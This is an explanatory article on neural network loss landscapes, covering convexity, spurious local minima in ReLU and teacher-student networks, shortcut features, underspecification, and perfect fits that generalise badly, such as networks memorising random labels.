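# Non-convex loss landscapes, spurious local minima and which decision boundaries generalise

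## Why many decision boundaries fit the same training data

A neural network is a function whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training is the search for weights that make the network's outputs match a set of labelled examples. When the labels are categories, the network is a classifier. It divides the space of possible inputs into regions, each with one label, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs where the label changes.

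Training examples fix the label at a finite number of points, so many boundaries can classify every example correctly. The people who build a classifier usually want the boundary of the intended rule, which is the process that actually assigns the labels. They may not get it for two reasons, which are easy to confuse. The examples may be too few, or too alike, to single out the intended rule, or training may end at different weights depending on the weights it starts from. Two models with only two weights each are enough to show that either problem can occur without the other.

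### What training minimises

Training needs a loss function ℓ, which measures how far an output f(x; w) lies from the correct label y. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define the empirical risk on m training examples as the average loss:

R(w) = (1/m) · Σ ℓ(f(x; w), y), with the sum running over the m examples (x, y).

Here w stands for all the weights together. The loss landscape is the surface formed by plotting the empirical risk for every possible w, and training descends that surface.

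The natural loss for a classifier is the 0–1 loss, which counts 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. It is nearly useless for training because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the number of errors unchanged, so the slope is zero and there is no downhill direction to follow. Belkin (2021), in *Fit without fear*, points to its discontinuity, and Grosse and Ba, in *CSC421/2516 Lectures 7–8*, list the loss as an example of a plateau, a flat region of the landscape.

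Practitioners minimise a smooth substitute for the number of training errors, commonly cross-entropy. If the label y is +1 or −1 and the network outputs a score s whose sign is the predicted label, the cross-entropy loss for that example is log(1 + e^(−y·s)). This loss is large for a confident wrong answer, about 0.69 for a score of zero, and close to zero for a confident right answer, but it never reaches zero. Even after a network labels every training example correctly, the loss still has a slope, so training keeps changing the weights.

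Gradient descent is the standard way of following that slope. The gradient ∇R(w) is the direction in which the empirical risk rises fastest, so each update moves the weights the opposite way:

new w = w − h · ∇R(w)

Here h is the step size, or learning rate. Petersen and Zech explain that too large a step can overshoot the minimum and too small a step slows progress. Most training uses stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each update, because going through millions of examples for every step would take too much computation.

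### A classifier with two weights

Suppose a classifier takes two numbers, x1 and x2, and outputs the sign of w1·x1 + w2·x2. Its decision boundary is the line through the origin where that sum is zero. The training set has two examples, the point (1, 2) with label +1 and the point (−1, −2) with label −1.

Suppose the intended rule uses only x1, so the correct label is +1 when x1 is positive and −1 when it is negative. In the training set, x2 predicts the label just as well, although the rule does not use it. An input feature like x2 is a shortcut feature, often called a "spurious feature" in research papers.

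The classifier gets the point (1, 2) right when w1 + 2·w2 > 0. The point (−1, −2) gives the same condition because it is the mirror image of the first, so it adds no information. Every pair of weights that meets this condition fits the training data perfectly, and these pairs fill half of the plane of possible weights.

The classifiers in that half-plane have little else in common. The table lists five. Its third column shows the label each assigns to the new point (1, −2), where the two features disagree and the intended label is +1. The last column shows how often each would contradict the intended rule if inputs were equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin.

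| Weights (w1, w2) | w1 + 2·w2 | Label for (1, −2) | Contradicts the intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the intended rule | 1 | +1 | 0% |
| (3, −1) | 1 | +1 | 10% |
| (1, 2) | 5 | −1 | 35% |
| (0, 1), the shortcut alone | 2 | −1 | 50% |
| (−1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 75% |

The last row uses x1 backwards and still makes no training errors. Other weights in the half-plane come close to 85%.

The smooth cross-entropy loss does not determine which boundary to choose either. Both examples contribute log(1 + e^(−(w1 + 2·w2))), so the risk depends on the weights only through the sum w1 + 2·w2. The risk is 0.31 at (1, 0) and 0.007 at (1, 2), but it is also 0.007 at (5, 0), which has the same boundary as (1, 0). The lower risk at (1, 2) is therefore not evidence for the boundary that relies on x2. For any boundary that fits the data, scaling up the weights brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

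Belkin notes that, in general, infinitely many functions minimise the empirical risk, and the problem has a definite answer only after the set of candidates is restricted. Here, even the severe restriction to straight lines through the origin does not give a definite answer.

### Two meanings of "generalise"

Whether these five classifiers "generalise" depends on which of two questions the word stands for.

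In statistical learning theory, generalisation means doing well on new examples. The theory assumes that these and the training examples are independent draws from one probability distribution D. Petersen and Zech define the risk of a network as its expected loss on a fresh draw from D, and a network generalises when its risk is not much above its empirical risk. This is generalisation within the training distribution, which can be measured on a held-out test set taken at random from the same pool of data.

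A classifier that fits its training data may not follow the intended rule once the distribution changes. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes how features that were predictive in training may become irrelevant or misleading on data from other distributions, so a model that relies on them does worse. Empirical risk is computed only on data from the training distribution, so the training objective does not determine how the model performs on other distributions.

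Suppose x2 always equals 2·x1 in the training distribution of the running example, as it does in both examples. Every new input then has the form (x1, 2·x1), and the classifier's score on it is x1 · (w1 + 2·w2). For every weight pair that fits the training data, this score has the same sign as x1. All five classifiers in the table therefore make no errors on a test set of any size drawn from this distribution. Their predictions can differ only on inputs where x2 is not equal to 2·x1.

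Petersen and Zech give the example of someone who rates coffees to predict the quality of those they haven't tasted, but never buys any that cost less than one euro. A model fitted to these ratings cannot learn the quality of cheap coffee, because the data contain nothing about it. The model's risk can still be low, because the same person will keep avoiding cheap coffee and the model will rarely have to judge one. The risk may not stay low if a colleague with different shopping habits uses the model.

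The problem is common in working systems. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors with equally strong held-out performance in the training domain. The study found that such predictors can behave very differently in deployment, with examples from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, clinical risk prediction and genomics. As with the rows of the table, held-out performance did not distinguish these predictors.

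### Convex and non-convex landscapes

So far nothing has depended on the shape of the loss landscape. The key property of shape is convexity. A function g is convex if, for any two points u and v and any λ between 0 and 1,

g(λ·u + (1 − λ)·v) ≤ λ·g(u) + (1 − λ)·g(v).

A function is convex if the straight line joining any two points on its surface never dips below the surface. A bowl is convex, and so is a long trough with a flat floor. A function is non-convex if any such line dips below the surface.

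A global minimum is a point where a function has its lowest value. A local minimum is a point where no small move lowers the value, and it is called spurious if it is not global. This use of "spurious" is unrelated to spurious features. At a saddle point the gradient is zero, but the surface curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. Convex functions have no spurious local minima, so a descent that keeps going downhill approaches the lowest value. Grosse and Ba note that this applies to logistic regression, a linear score trained with cross-entropy. The two-weight classifier above is an example.

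Hidden units make the loss landscape non-convex. A hidden unit, which sits between input and output, takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed non-linear function and passes the result on through an outgoing weight. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged but gives a different point in the landscape with the same loss.

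Sarkar's *Non-Convex optimization and shape of minima* gives an example with two weights where the settings (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both work but their midpoint, (0, 0), does not. One network that behaves this way outputs relu(w1·x) + relu(w2·x), where relu replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Suppose the network is trained to output the absolute value of x, using the inputs 1 and −1 and mean squared error as the loss. At (1, −1), one unit handles positive inputs and the other handles negative inputs, so the loss is 0. At (−1, 1), the units swap roles and the loss is still 0. At (0, 0), the network outputs zero for every input and the loss is 1. A convex loss could be at most 0 at that midpoint, so this loss is not convex.

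Grosse and Ba extend the argument to any layer with K hidden units. The units can be ordered in K! ways, all with the same loss. If the landscape were convex, the average of all these weight settings would have to do at least as well as the original network. But averaging makes every hidden unit identical, and a layer of identical units can do little more than a single unit. A trained network that needs its different units would therefore have a higher loss after averaging, so the landscape is not convex. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019) gives the number of equivalent settings as the product of the factorials of the hidden-layer widths, provided no two units in a layer have the same weights. Two hidden layers of ten units each give about 13 trillion.

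ReLU units also have a continuous symmetry. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) notes that multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, leaves the network's function unchanged.

Petersen and Zech show that with a convex loss, the empirical risk is convex in the network's outputs, so all of this non-convexity comes from how the outputs depend on the weights. Averaging the outputs of the two absolute-value networks gives the absolute value again, but averaging their weights ruins the fit.

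Saddle points come out of the same symmetry. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) plots a loss in two interchangeable weights:

log(½·((w1 + w2 − 3)² + (w1·w2 − 2)²) + 1)

The loss has two global minima, at (1, 2) and (2, 1), and a saddle between them where both weights are about 1.44. If gradient descent starts with w1 equal to w2, it stays on that line and ends at the saddle. If w1 starts even slightly larger, gradient descent with small enough steps leads to (2, 1). This is one reason to start training from random weights. The University of Edinburgh's *Fitting and initializing neural networks* explains that hidden units with identical starting weights receive identical updates and remain copies of each other.

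Minima that differ only in the order of a network's units give the same decision boundary, so the choice between them is harmless. Researchers dispute how much of the non-convexity is of this kind. Sharma, Kwok and Denton (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, describe earlier work arguing that essentially all of it is, because if the units of one trained network are suitably reordered, the loss barely rises along the straight path to another. That claim concerns networks that have already trained, and it cannot hold for every point where training might stop. For example, the absolute-value network has a spurious local minimum at (0.5, 0.5), where both units respond to positive inputs and neither responds to negative ones. The loss there is 0.5, no small change lowers it, and no reordering turns this setting into (1, −1).

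### Ambiguity without non-convexity, and the reverse

The classifier with the shortcut has a convex loss landscape and no spurious local minima, but a half-plane of solutions still fits its training data because there is too little data. The absolute-value network's two training examples determine its function completely, since only (1, −1) and (−1, 1) reach zero loss and both compute the absolute value. However, its loss landscape is non-convex, and training can fail on it.

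Petersen and Zech prove that a convex function can have no minimiser, exactly one, or infinitely many. With cross-entropy, the shortcut example has none, because the loss keeps shrinking as the weights grow. With squared error on the score, it has infinitely many, because the empirical risk becomes (w1 + 2·w2 − 1)², which is zero along a whole line. The intended rule, (1, 0), and the shortcut, (0, 0.5), both lie on this line, so gradient descent started at either point stays there. Even in a convex problem, the starting point can therefore determine the boundary if the loss has many minimisers.

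Adding a strictly convex penalty removes the dependence on the starting point. The usual choice is to add λ·(w1² + w2²) to the empirical risk, where λ is a small positive number, which penalises large weights. The loss then curves upward in every direction instead of having a flat floor. Petersen and Zech prove that such a function has exactly one minimiser and that gradient descent with a small enough fixed step size converges to it from every starting point. In the example, the minimiser is (1, 2)/(5 + λ).

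A unique answer is not necessarily the intended one. This answer puts twice as much weight on the shortcut as on x1, and it draws the boundary in the 35% row of the table. Gradient descent from zero weights heads in the same direction even without a penalty. The penalty puts more weight on x2 because x2 has larger values in the data, but that difference comes from the units of measurement and has no bearing on the rule. An extra training example in which the two features disagree would provide the kind of information that is missing.

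In the absolute-value network, the same penalty does not even produce a single answer. With λ = 0.1 and small steps, gradient descent from (0.2, −0.3) reaches about (0.83, −0.83), which gives a slightly shrunken version of the right function. From (0.2, 0.3), it reaches about (0.45, 0.45), where the network outputs zero for every negative input. The penalty applies equally in both regions and does not remove the barrier between them. Adding examples of the absolute value at other inputs would not fix the second run either, because neither unit responds to negative inputs, so negative examples contribute zero gradient.

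Modern networks typically have more weights than they need to fit the training data. In this case, according to Belkin, the weight settings that fit the data exactly form continuous families, and the loss landscape is not convex even close to them. The solution that training returns "depends on the specifics of the optimization process". Only some of these solutions predict new data well.

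## Spurious local minima: when training gets stuck at a poor fit

Gradient descent can get stuck even with one hidden unit and one training example. For example, a network with a single weight w outputs relu(w·x) and is trained with squared error on the input x = 1 with label y = 1. The loss is (relu(w) − 1)², which is 0 at w = 1. For every negative w, the unit outputs 0 and the loss is 1. The gradient there is zero, so gradient descent that starts at w = −0.5 never moves. Every negative w is a spurious local minimum, and a random start that is equally likely to be positive or negative lands on such a minimum half the time.

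Larger networks contain the same trap. Most hidden units also have a bias, a trainable constant b added to the weighted sum, so they output relu(w·x + b). When b is negative enough, w·x + b is below zero for every training input, so the unit is inactive on all of them. If every unit in a hidden layer is inactive, the network gives the same output for all training inputs. The best constant output for squared error is the average label. Once the weights produce the best constant for the loss being used, small changes cannot lower the loss, because they leave every unit in that layer inactive and can only move the output away from its best value.

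A wide layer rarely starts with every unit inactive. If each of 100 units is inactive with probability one half, independently of the others, all of them are inactive in about one of every 10³⁰ random initialisations. It is harder to tell whether spurious local minima exist when the hidden units are active, and whether gradient descent gets stuck in them.

### Linear networks and activations with a straight segment

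Early hopes for a landscape without spurious local minima came from linear networks, in which each hidden unit passes on its weighted sum unchanged. According to Christof and Kowalczyk's *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima* (2022), Kawaguchi proved that these networks have none. The smallest such network outputs w2·w1·x, and its loss on the training example above is (w1·w2 − 1)². This loss is not convex, since (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both fit the example but their midpoint, (0, 0), does not. The midpoint is a saddle point rather than a local minimum, because raising both weights together lowers the loss.

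A linear network can only compute linear functions, however many layers it has. Researchers conjectured that the good behaviour would carry over to networks with non-linear units. Christof and Kowalczyk prove that it does not for a very broad class of them. Their theorem concerns the activation function, which is the fixed function that a hidden unit applies to its weighted sum. It covers networks of any depth whose activation functions are continuous, are not polynomials and have a straight, sloping segment somewhere. ReLU qualifies because it is straight for positive inputs. The remaining assumptions are:

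- every hidden layer has at least two units;
- the inputs come from a closed and bounded set, which may be a finite training set;
- the target is not affine, meaning that it is not a linear function plus a constant;
- the loss is differentiable, has a non-zero slope whenever the network's output differs from the target, and has a best affine fit.

Squared error meets the conditions on the loss. Under these assumptions, the landscape has a continuum of spurious local minima, each with the same loss as the best affine fit.

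One can construct a spurious local minimum by choosing the weights and biases so that every hidden unit stays on its straight segment for all the inputs. The network then computes an affine function, and still does after any small change to the weights. If it computes the best affine function, no small change can lower the loss.

Proving that a lower loss exists elsewhere is harder, and earlier authors did it by constructing better weights by hand for particular architectures. Christof and Kowalczyk instead use the universal approximation theorem, which states that a wide enough network can approximate any continuous function on such a set. From it they derive that, even in a network of fixed size, any non-zero linear measurement of the output can be made arbitrarily large by choosing the weights. Because the best affine fit misses the target, changing the fitted function in some direction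 would still lower the loss, and some network function points in such a direction. With two units per layer, one unit can carry the affine fit while the other adds a small amount of that function, which lowers the loss.

A companion theorem generalises the inactive-unit trap to activation functions with a flat segment, such as ReLU for negative inputs. It requires only one layer with such an activation function and no minimum width. The loss at these minima equals that of the best constant fit. In a network with p weights and biases, the minima form a set of dimension at least p − 1. For the affine version, the dimension is at least p − d − 1, where d is the number of inputs.

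Neither theorem bounds how often training ends at such a point. Christof and Kowalczyk cite earlier proofs that, for squared error on finite data, the loss at these minima can be arbitrarily far above the lowest achievable loss, and that a penalty on the size of the weights does not always remove them.

### Why very wide networks seem to be an exception

These theorems hold at any width. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) cites a series of older papers that found no spurious local minima in networks that are large enough compared with the data set. The two sets of results seem to conflict only when the conditions on the hidden units are left unstated.

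Suppose a network has m training examples and at least m units in its last hidden layer. Each unit's outputs on the m examples form a vector. If m of these vectors are linearly independent, then for any set of labels, some choice of outgoing weights fits the labels exactly. Squared error is convex in the outgoing weights, so unless the current weights already fit the labels exactly, the error decreases along the straight line from the current outgoing weights to the exact fit. The current weights therefore cannot be a spurious local minimum.

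The argument fails wherever too few of the hidden outputs are linearly independent. Inactive units all output zero. Units on a straight segment of their activation function output affine functions of the input, and at most d + 1 of those are independent. The minima that Christof and Kowalczyk construct lie in exactly these regions, and adding units does not remove those regions.

Some results on wide networks rule out only bad valleys, which are regions from which every path to a lower loss must first climb. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*, point out that a width bound that depends on the number of samples can exclude bad valleys without excluding flat spurious minima. In the one-unit network, for example, a path from the spurious minimum at w = −0.5 runs level to w = 0 and then down to w = 1, so the minimum is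 not in a bad valley. The absolute-value network has a similar path from its spurious minimum at (0.5, 0.5), along which the loss stays at 0.5 until (1, 0) and then falls as the second weight becomes negative. Gradient descent does not follow either path, because the gradient is zero on the level stretch.

### Learning from a teacher network

The traps so far rely on bounded inputs, biases or a small training set. Safran and Shamir studied a problem with none of these. They generated the labels with a fixed network, the teacher, and trained a second network of the same kind, the student, to match it. Each network outputs the sum of relu(w·x) over its hidden units, with no biases and every outgoing weight fixed at 1. The inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, in which the features are independent and every direction is equally likely. The loss is half the expected squared difference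 between the two outputs over the whole distribution. Researchers call this the population loss to distinguish it from the empirical risk on a sample.

Safran and Shamir simplified the problem by giving the teacher orthonormal weight vectors, which have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. They proved that spurious local minima still exist when teacher and student have the same number of units, for every number from 6 to 20. They also proved it for several students with one unit more than the teacher, such as 9 units against 8 and 20 against 19. These minima exist even though the student could reach zero loss by copying the teacher exactly. Inactive units can't explain them either, because every unit with non-zero weights responds to half of all inputs.

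Their proof starts from an ordinary training run, because nobody had a formula for the points where the gradient vanishes. They ran gradient descent until the gradient was nearly zero and the loss was clearly positive. Call the size of the remaining gradient ε. Let λ be the smallest curvature of the loss in any direction at that point, and let B be a bound on how fast the curvature changes nearby. At a distance t from the point, the loss exceeds its value at the point by at least

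t · (λt/2 − Bt²/6 − ε).

If ε is small enough compared with λ, this is positive for some small t. The loss is then higher everywhere on a small sphere than at its centre, so the lowest point inside the sphere is a local minimum. A limit on how quickly the loss can change shows that it is not zero at this minimum. Safran and Shamir bounded all these quantities using software whose digits are guaranteed to be correct, so rounding errors cannot invalidate the proof. For six units, a local minimum lies within about 10⁻⁷ of the point where training stopped.

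The spurious minima persist when the teacher's weight vectors are only nearly orthogonal, because a small disturbance of the loss does not destroy them. When the input dimension is high, random vectors are nearly orthogonal, so Safran and Shamir conclude that the loss has these minima for nearly all random teachers of the relevant sizes.

Gradient descent also reaches spurious minima. In 1,000 runs for each size, with equally many units in the student and teacher networks, the share that ended at a verified spurious minimum was 0.3% with 6 units, 34.6% with 10, 80.3% with 15 and 94% with 20. Giving the student one more unit than the teacher reduced this share to 49.1% for a teacher with 19 units and to 0.1% for a teacher with 10. With two or more extra units, and students of up to 20 units, no run ended at a verified spurious minimum.

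The loss at these minima is low, about 0.025 for six units, compared with about 3.9 for a student that always outputs zero. Students stuck at these minima have learned most of the teacher's function but cannot learn the rest.

### Sorting the minima by units that point the wrong way

In the six-unit minimum, five student units nearly copy five teacher units, each with a component of 0.99 along its own teacher vector. The sixth student unit has a component of −0.60 along the remaining teacher vector, so it points away from the direction it should match. The other five compensate with a component of 0.31 each along that vector.

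Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, use this pattern to sort the minima into families by the number of anti-aligned student units, which are units that point against a teacher vector. Each family has its own loss, and the final losses of simulated training runs cluster at these values.

A family stays in place because the aligned units turn and change length to offset the error that an anti-aligned unit causes. The gradient on the anti-aligned unit then vanishes, so gradient descent does not turn it round. More anti-aligned units need more compensation, and beyond some number the arrangement becomes unstable.

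To calculate the losses, Huang and colleagues replace the individual weights with two tables of overlaps (inner products), one between student units and the other between student and teacher units. The population loss depends only on these overlaps, so the equations for a point with zero gradient have the same form in any input dimension. These equations are exact but hard to solve in general, so Huang and colleagues assume that units of the same type, aligned or anti-aligned, have the same pattern of overlaps. This leaves only a few unknowns. Simulations support the assumption, but it is unproven, and the list could omit minima without this symmetry.

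The table shows where gradient descent ended in Huang and colleagues' simulations, which used a teacher of 17 units and 10,000 random starts for each student width.

| Anti-aligned student units | 17 student units | 18 student units | 19 student units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
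| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

Adding one unit eliminates the family of minima with a single anti-aligned unit. Huang and colleagues find no stable solution of the equations for that family, and no run ended in it. Families with two or more anti-aligned units remain. Their minima are coupled arrangements that exist only in the wider network, rather than minima of the narrower network with an idle unit attached. When Huang and colleagues attached an idle unit to a minimum of the narrower network and disturbed the weights slightly, training moved away from that minimum, whereas training returned to it without the extra unit.

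Safran and Shamir saw no spurious minima with two extra units in 1,000 runs per size, but the last column of the table has 36 in 10,000. The exact benefit of the second extra unit is uncertain. Another table in the same paper, comparing training methods, shows plain gradient descent reaching the global minimum in 77.50% of runs with 19 student units, not 99.63%. Training the outgoing weights as well raises this to 99.48%. When the student and teacher have equal widths, it gives 13.24%, almost the same as with fixed outgoing weights, so training these weights does not remove the spurious minima by itself.

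Mathematicians had already shown that some networks lose their spurious local minima as their width goes to infinity. Huang and colleagues note that those results give little guidance on how wide a real network must be. Their own figures suggest that one or two extra units can be enough to avoid these minima in most runs, at least when the teacher is orthonormal and has around 20 units.

### A trap that survives at every width

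Zimmermann and colleagues use a teacher of only three units to show that spurious minima can persist in this setting no matter how many extra units the student has. The inputs are still Gaussian and the networks still have no biases, but the student now learns its outgoing weights. They describe each unit by the direction of its incoming weight vector and by its mass, which is the length of that vector times the outgoing weight. Because of ReLU's scaling symmetry, only these two quantities affect the output.

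The teacher has two inputs and three units of mass 1, at angles of 0°, 150° and 240°. Zimmermann and colleagues prove that a student with three units has a spurious local minimum with masses of about 1.00, 1.39 and 0.60 at angles of about 320°, 190° and 65°. None of these angles is close to a teacher angle. The proof follows Safran and Shamir's strategy but bounds the curvature throughout a small box around the candidate, which shows that the box contains exactly one minimum. The teacher's output has a crease where its first unit switches on, and no student unit in the box has a crease there, so the two functions cannot be equal and the loss at the minimum is positive.

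For wider students, the proof splits the third student unit into several units with the same direction and divides its mass among them, which leaves the network's output unchanged. Moving these copies slightly apart cannot give a lower loss than placing them all at their average direction, because the part of the loss that depends on their direction is convex there. The split network is therefore still at a local minimum, for any number of copies. The minimum is also flat, since moving mass from one copy to another does not change the loss.

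The theorem proves that the trap exists but not how often training falls into it. In the wide version, all the units share three directions. Random starting weights are not arranged that way, although training can bring units together. The fit is also fairly close, with a loss of about 0.004 calculated from the published masses and angles, compared with 0.97 for a network that always outputs zero. The trap does not contradict the simulations in which extra units help, because those simulations use different, orthonormal teachers and measure how often training fails.

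### How a skip connection removes it

Adding a skip connection removes this trap. A skip connection carries the input past a hidden layer, and in this case it adds a learned linear term b·x to the output. Zimmermann and colleagues prove that, with such a term, every local minimum has zero loss if four conditions hold:

- the teacher's outgoing weights are positive;
- the teacher's weight vectors all lie in one plane, which the authors call planar features;
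- the student has at least as many hidden units as the teacher;
- the student's outgoing weights at the minimum are not negative.

The proof starts from the identity relu(z) = |z|/2 + z/2. The z/2 term in each unit is linear, and the skip connection can supply any linear function through b, so it absorbs these terms and leaves a network of absolute-value units. Without a skip connection, the loss has an extra term that grows with the difference between the student's and teacher's mass-weighted sums of vectors, so the same units have to match both the absolute-value part and the linear part.

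Suppose an absolute-value student is at a local minimum with positive loss. All its weight vectors must lie in the teacher's plane, and none of its units can have zero mass, because such a unit could rotate to a direction in which growing would reduce the loss. An absolute-value unit gives the same output for an input and its negative, so each unit corresponds to a line through the origin of that plane, and the lines can be ordered by angle around the circle.

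Zimmermann and colleagues then study how the mismatch between student and teacher varies with the angle. The mismatch obeys the same equation as the shape of an elastic ring under point forces, with forces in one direction at the student lines and in the opposite direction at the teacher lines. They use this equation to show that at least one teacher line lies between any two neighbouring student lines, and they also show that rotating two student units that share a line could lower the loss. So there must be at least as many teacher lines as student units, which is impossible if the student is wider than the teacher.

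If the widths are equal, the student and teacher lines must alternate exactly. For this case, the paper gives an explicit change of weights that rotates all the student units in the same direction and lowers the loss.

The equal-width case is also where the proof is hardest for a human to check. Generative AI played a large part in finding the proofs, which Zimmermann and colleagues verified in Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its axioms and earlier results. The paper's appendix explains the ideas and leaves the full proofs to the Lean code. The inequality behind the equal-width case came from an AI-assisted search, and they report that repeated attempts to turn it into a readable argument failed. The proof for a wider student does not need this inequality. Lean cannot confirm that the formal statements mean the same as the English ones, so the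 paper includes the formal definitions and main theorems for readers to compare.

The restriction to a plane matters because lines in a plane have an order around a circle, which lines in higher dimensions lack. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that the theorem holds without this restriction but do not know how to extend the argument. The orthonormal teachers with six or more units do not fit in a plane, so the theorem does not show whether a skip connection would remove their spurious minima.

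It also does not contradict Christof and Kowalczyk, who remark that their results extend to networks with skip connections. Their networks have biases and bounded inputs, so every hidden unit can stay on one straight segment of its activation function for all inputs, even with a skip connection. With Gaussian inputs and no biases, a ReLU unit with non-zero weights always receives inputs on both sides of its bend.

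Zimmermann and colleagues only partly extend their result to finite training sets. If the inputs approximate the Gaussian distribution closely enough, every minimum that is the lowest point within a fixed distance has zero empirical risk. How close the approximation must be depends on that distance, and minima that are lowest only within a smaller distance could still have nonzero risk. How a skip connection affects deeper networks is also an open question.

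### Fitting the data and finding the rule

Zimmermann and colleagues prove that, with or without the skip connection, every student unit that contributes to the output lies in the span of the teacher's vectors at any local minimum with non-negative outgoing weights. A student trapped at such a minimum therefore ignores all input directions that are irrelevant to the teacher, even if it combines the relevant ones badly. This is encouraging, but standard Gaussian inputs make the irrelevant directions easier to ignore, because each one is statistically independent of the label and the data therefore contain no shortcut features.

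The population loss also removes the ambiguity left by a finite training set. Zero loss over the whole Gaussian distribution means that the student and teacher give the same output for every input, so any global minimum computes the intended rule.

Huang and colleagues observe that non-convexity does not usually stop people from training neural networks successfully. Large networks generally reach a training loss near zero despite spurious local minima. When they do, theorems about these minima cannot distinguish a network that follows the intended rule from one that fits every label but does poorly on new data, because both are at a global minimum.

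## Perfect fits that generalise badly, and how penalties and augmentation remove them

A bad global minimum is a setting of the weights that fits every training label but does poorly on new data. The two-weight classifier has many of them because its two examples impose only one condition on the weights. A network trained on 50,000 images also has them, and gradient descent can end at one.

### Fitting random labels

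In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels in standard image collections with random ones and trained ordinary networks on them. One of the collections was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes. Random labels are unrelated to the photographs, so nothing a network learns from them can help on the test set.

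The networks fitted the random labels. A small version of Inception, an image classifier with about 1.65 million weights, reached 100% training accuracy on both the true and the random labels. Its test accuracy was 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78%, about the same as guessing, after training on the random ones. Zhang and colleagues used the same training settings for both runs, and random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. Networks also fitted labels attached to images of pure noise.

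In other runs, Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels. The networks still fit the training set perfectly, but their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, up to 90%, the error rate of random guessing. At intermediate levels, the networks used the signal in the remaining true labels and memorised the random ones.

These results undermine an explanation of generalisation based on capacity, the range of labellings that a class of models can fit. If a class can fit few labellings, a good fit is unlikely to be luck, so it is evidence of a real pattern. The training error on random labels was almost zero, but *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) sets out why this explanation predicts that it should be high. The error on new data has to be high, and a simple class keeps the training error close to it.

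Rademacher complexity is a standard measure of capacity. For m training inputs and a class of functions h with outputs between −1 and 1, it is

E[ max over h of (1/m) · Σ s_i · h(x_i) ],

where each s_i is +1 or −1 with equal probability and E is the average over these random labels. A class that can fit any labels has a complexity of 1. The survey by E, Ma and colleagues (2020), *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning*, gives the usual guarantee: with high probability, a function's average on the training examples differs from its average over the whole distribution by at most twice the Rademacher complexity, plus a term that shrinks as the training set grows. With a complexity of 1 the guarantee is at least 2, and two averages between −1 and 1 can never differ by more than that. The guarantee is true but useless.

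Zhang and colleagues raise a similar objection to uniform stability, which measures how much the result of training can change when one example is replaced. Uniform stability does not depend on how the labels are distributed, so it cannot distinguish the two runs. An explanation that uses only the network's size, architecture and training algorithm cannot distinguish them either. The experiment does not rule out measures that depend on the fitted weights, such as their size or the margin, because these can differ between the runs.

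If a network can memorise random labels, its loss on the true labels must also have bad global minima, which fit the training set perfectly but generalise badly. One can find such a minimum by training the network to fit the training images with their true labels and the test images with wrong labels. The resulting network makes no errors on the training set but gets every test image wrong. A network that has memorised random labels is not itself an example, because it gets most of the true labels wrong.

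Zhang and colleagues prove that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and only 2m + d weights can fit any labels on m distinct examples with d input features. In their proof, the hidden units all share one incoming weight vector, chosen so that each example has a different weighted sum. The proof orders the examples by these sums and sets the biases so that the first example activates one unit, the second activates two, and so on. The outgoing weights can then be chosen one at a time, each fitting the next example's label without changing the output on earlier examples.

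*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) produces bad minima on real images by adding mislabelled examples to the training set, and finds that they usually occupy less volume than those reached by ordinary training.

### The global minima form a surface

Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, calculates the dimension of the continuous families of perfect fits that Belkin describes, for a network with p weights and biases, one output, a smooth activation function and squared error. If p is larger than the number of examples m, the settings with zero loss, if there are any, generically form a smooth surface of dimension p − m.

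The proof works by counting equations. Fitting one example exactly imposes one equation on the p weights, and its solutions normally form a surface of dimension p − 1. Each further example removes another dimension. The count can fail if the surfaces for different examples touch without crossing properly, but an arbitrarily small change to the labels prevents this. That is the sense of "generically" here. The two-weight classifier with squared error has a line of perfect fits because its mirrored examples give only one equation.

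With k outputs, each example imposes k equations. If the small Inception network had smooth activations and ten outputs trained with squared error, fitting CIFAR-10 exactly would impose 500,000 equations on the network's 1,649,402 weights. Any exact fits would generically form a surface of about 1.15 million dimensions.

Cooper also calculates the curvature at these minima. In the single-output case, the loss curves upwards in m independent directions and has zero curvature in the other p − m. Moving along the surface of minima changes the network's predictions on new inputs but keeps the training loss at zero, so the training loss has no gradient along that surface.

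The theorem requires a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU because of its corner at zero, although rounding off the corner is enough to meet the condition. Cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, so it has no surface of zero-loss solutions. Cooper's proof that exact fits exist also requires the last hidden layer to have at least as many units as there are examples, and few practical networks are that wide. In a later paper, *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020), Cooper places real networks in a less overparameterised regime where less is known, and expects exact fits to exist at much smaller widths.

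E and colleagues note that some minima on the surface generalise very poorly, and that the surface's curvature partly explains why different starting weights lead to different minima. *Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks* (2023) argues that most global minima of an overparameterised network generalise badly. It argues that the useful question is where the good minima lie within the set of global minima, which Cooper's dimension count does not answer.

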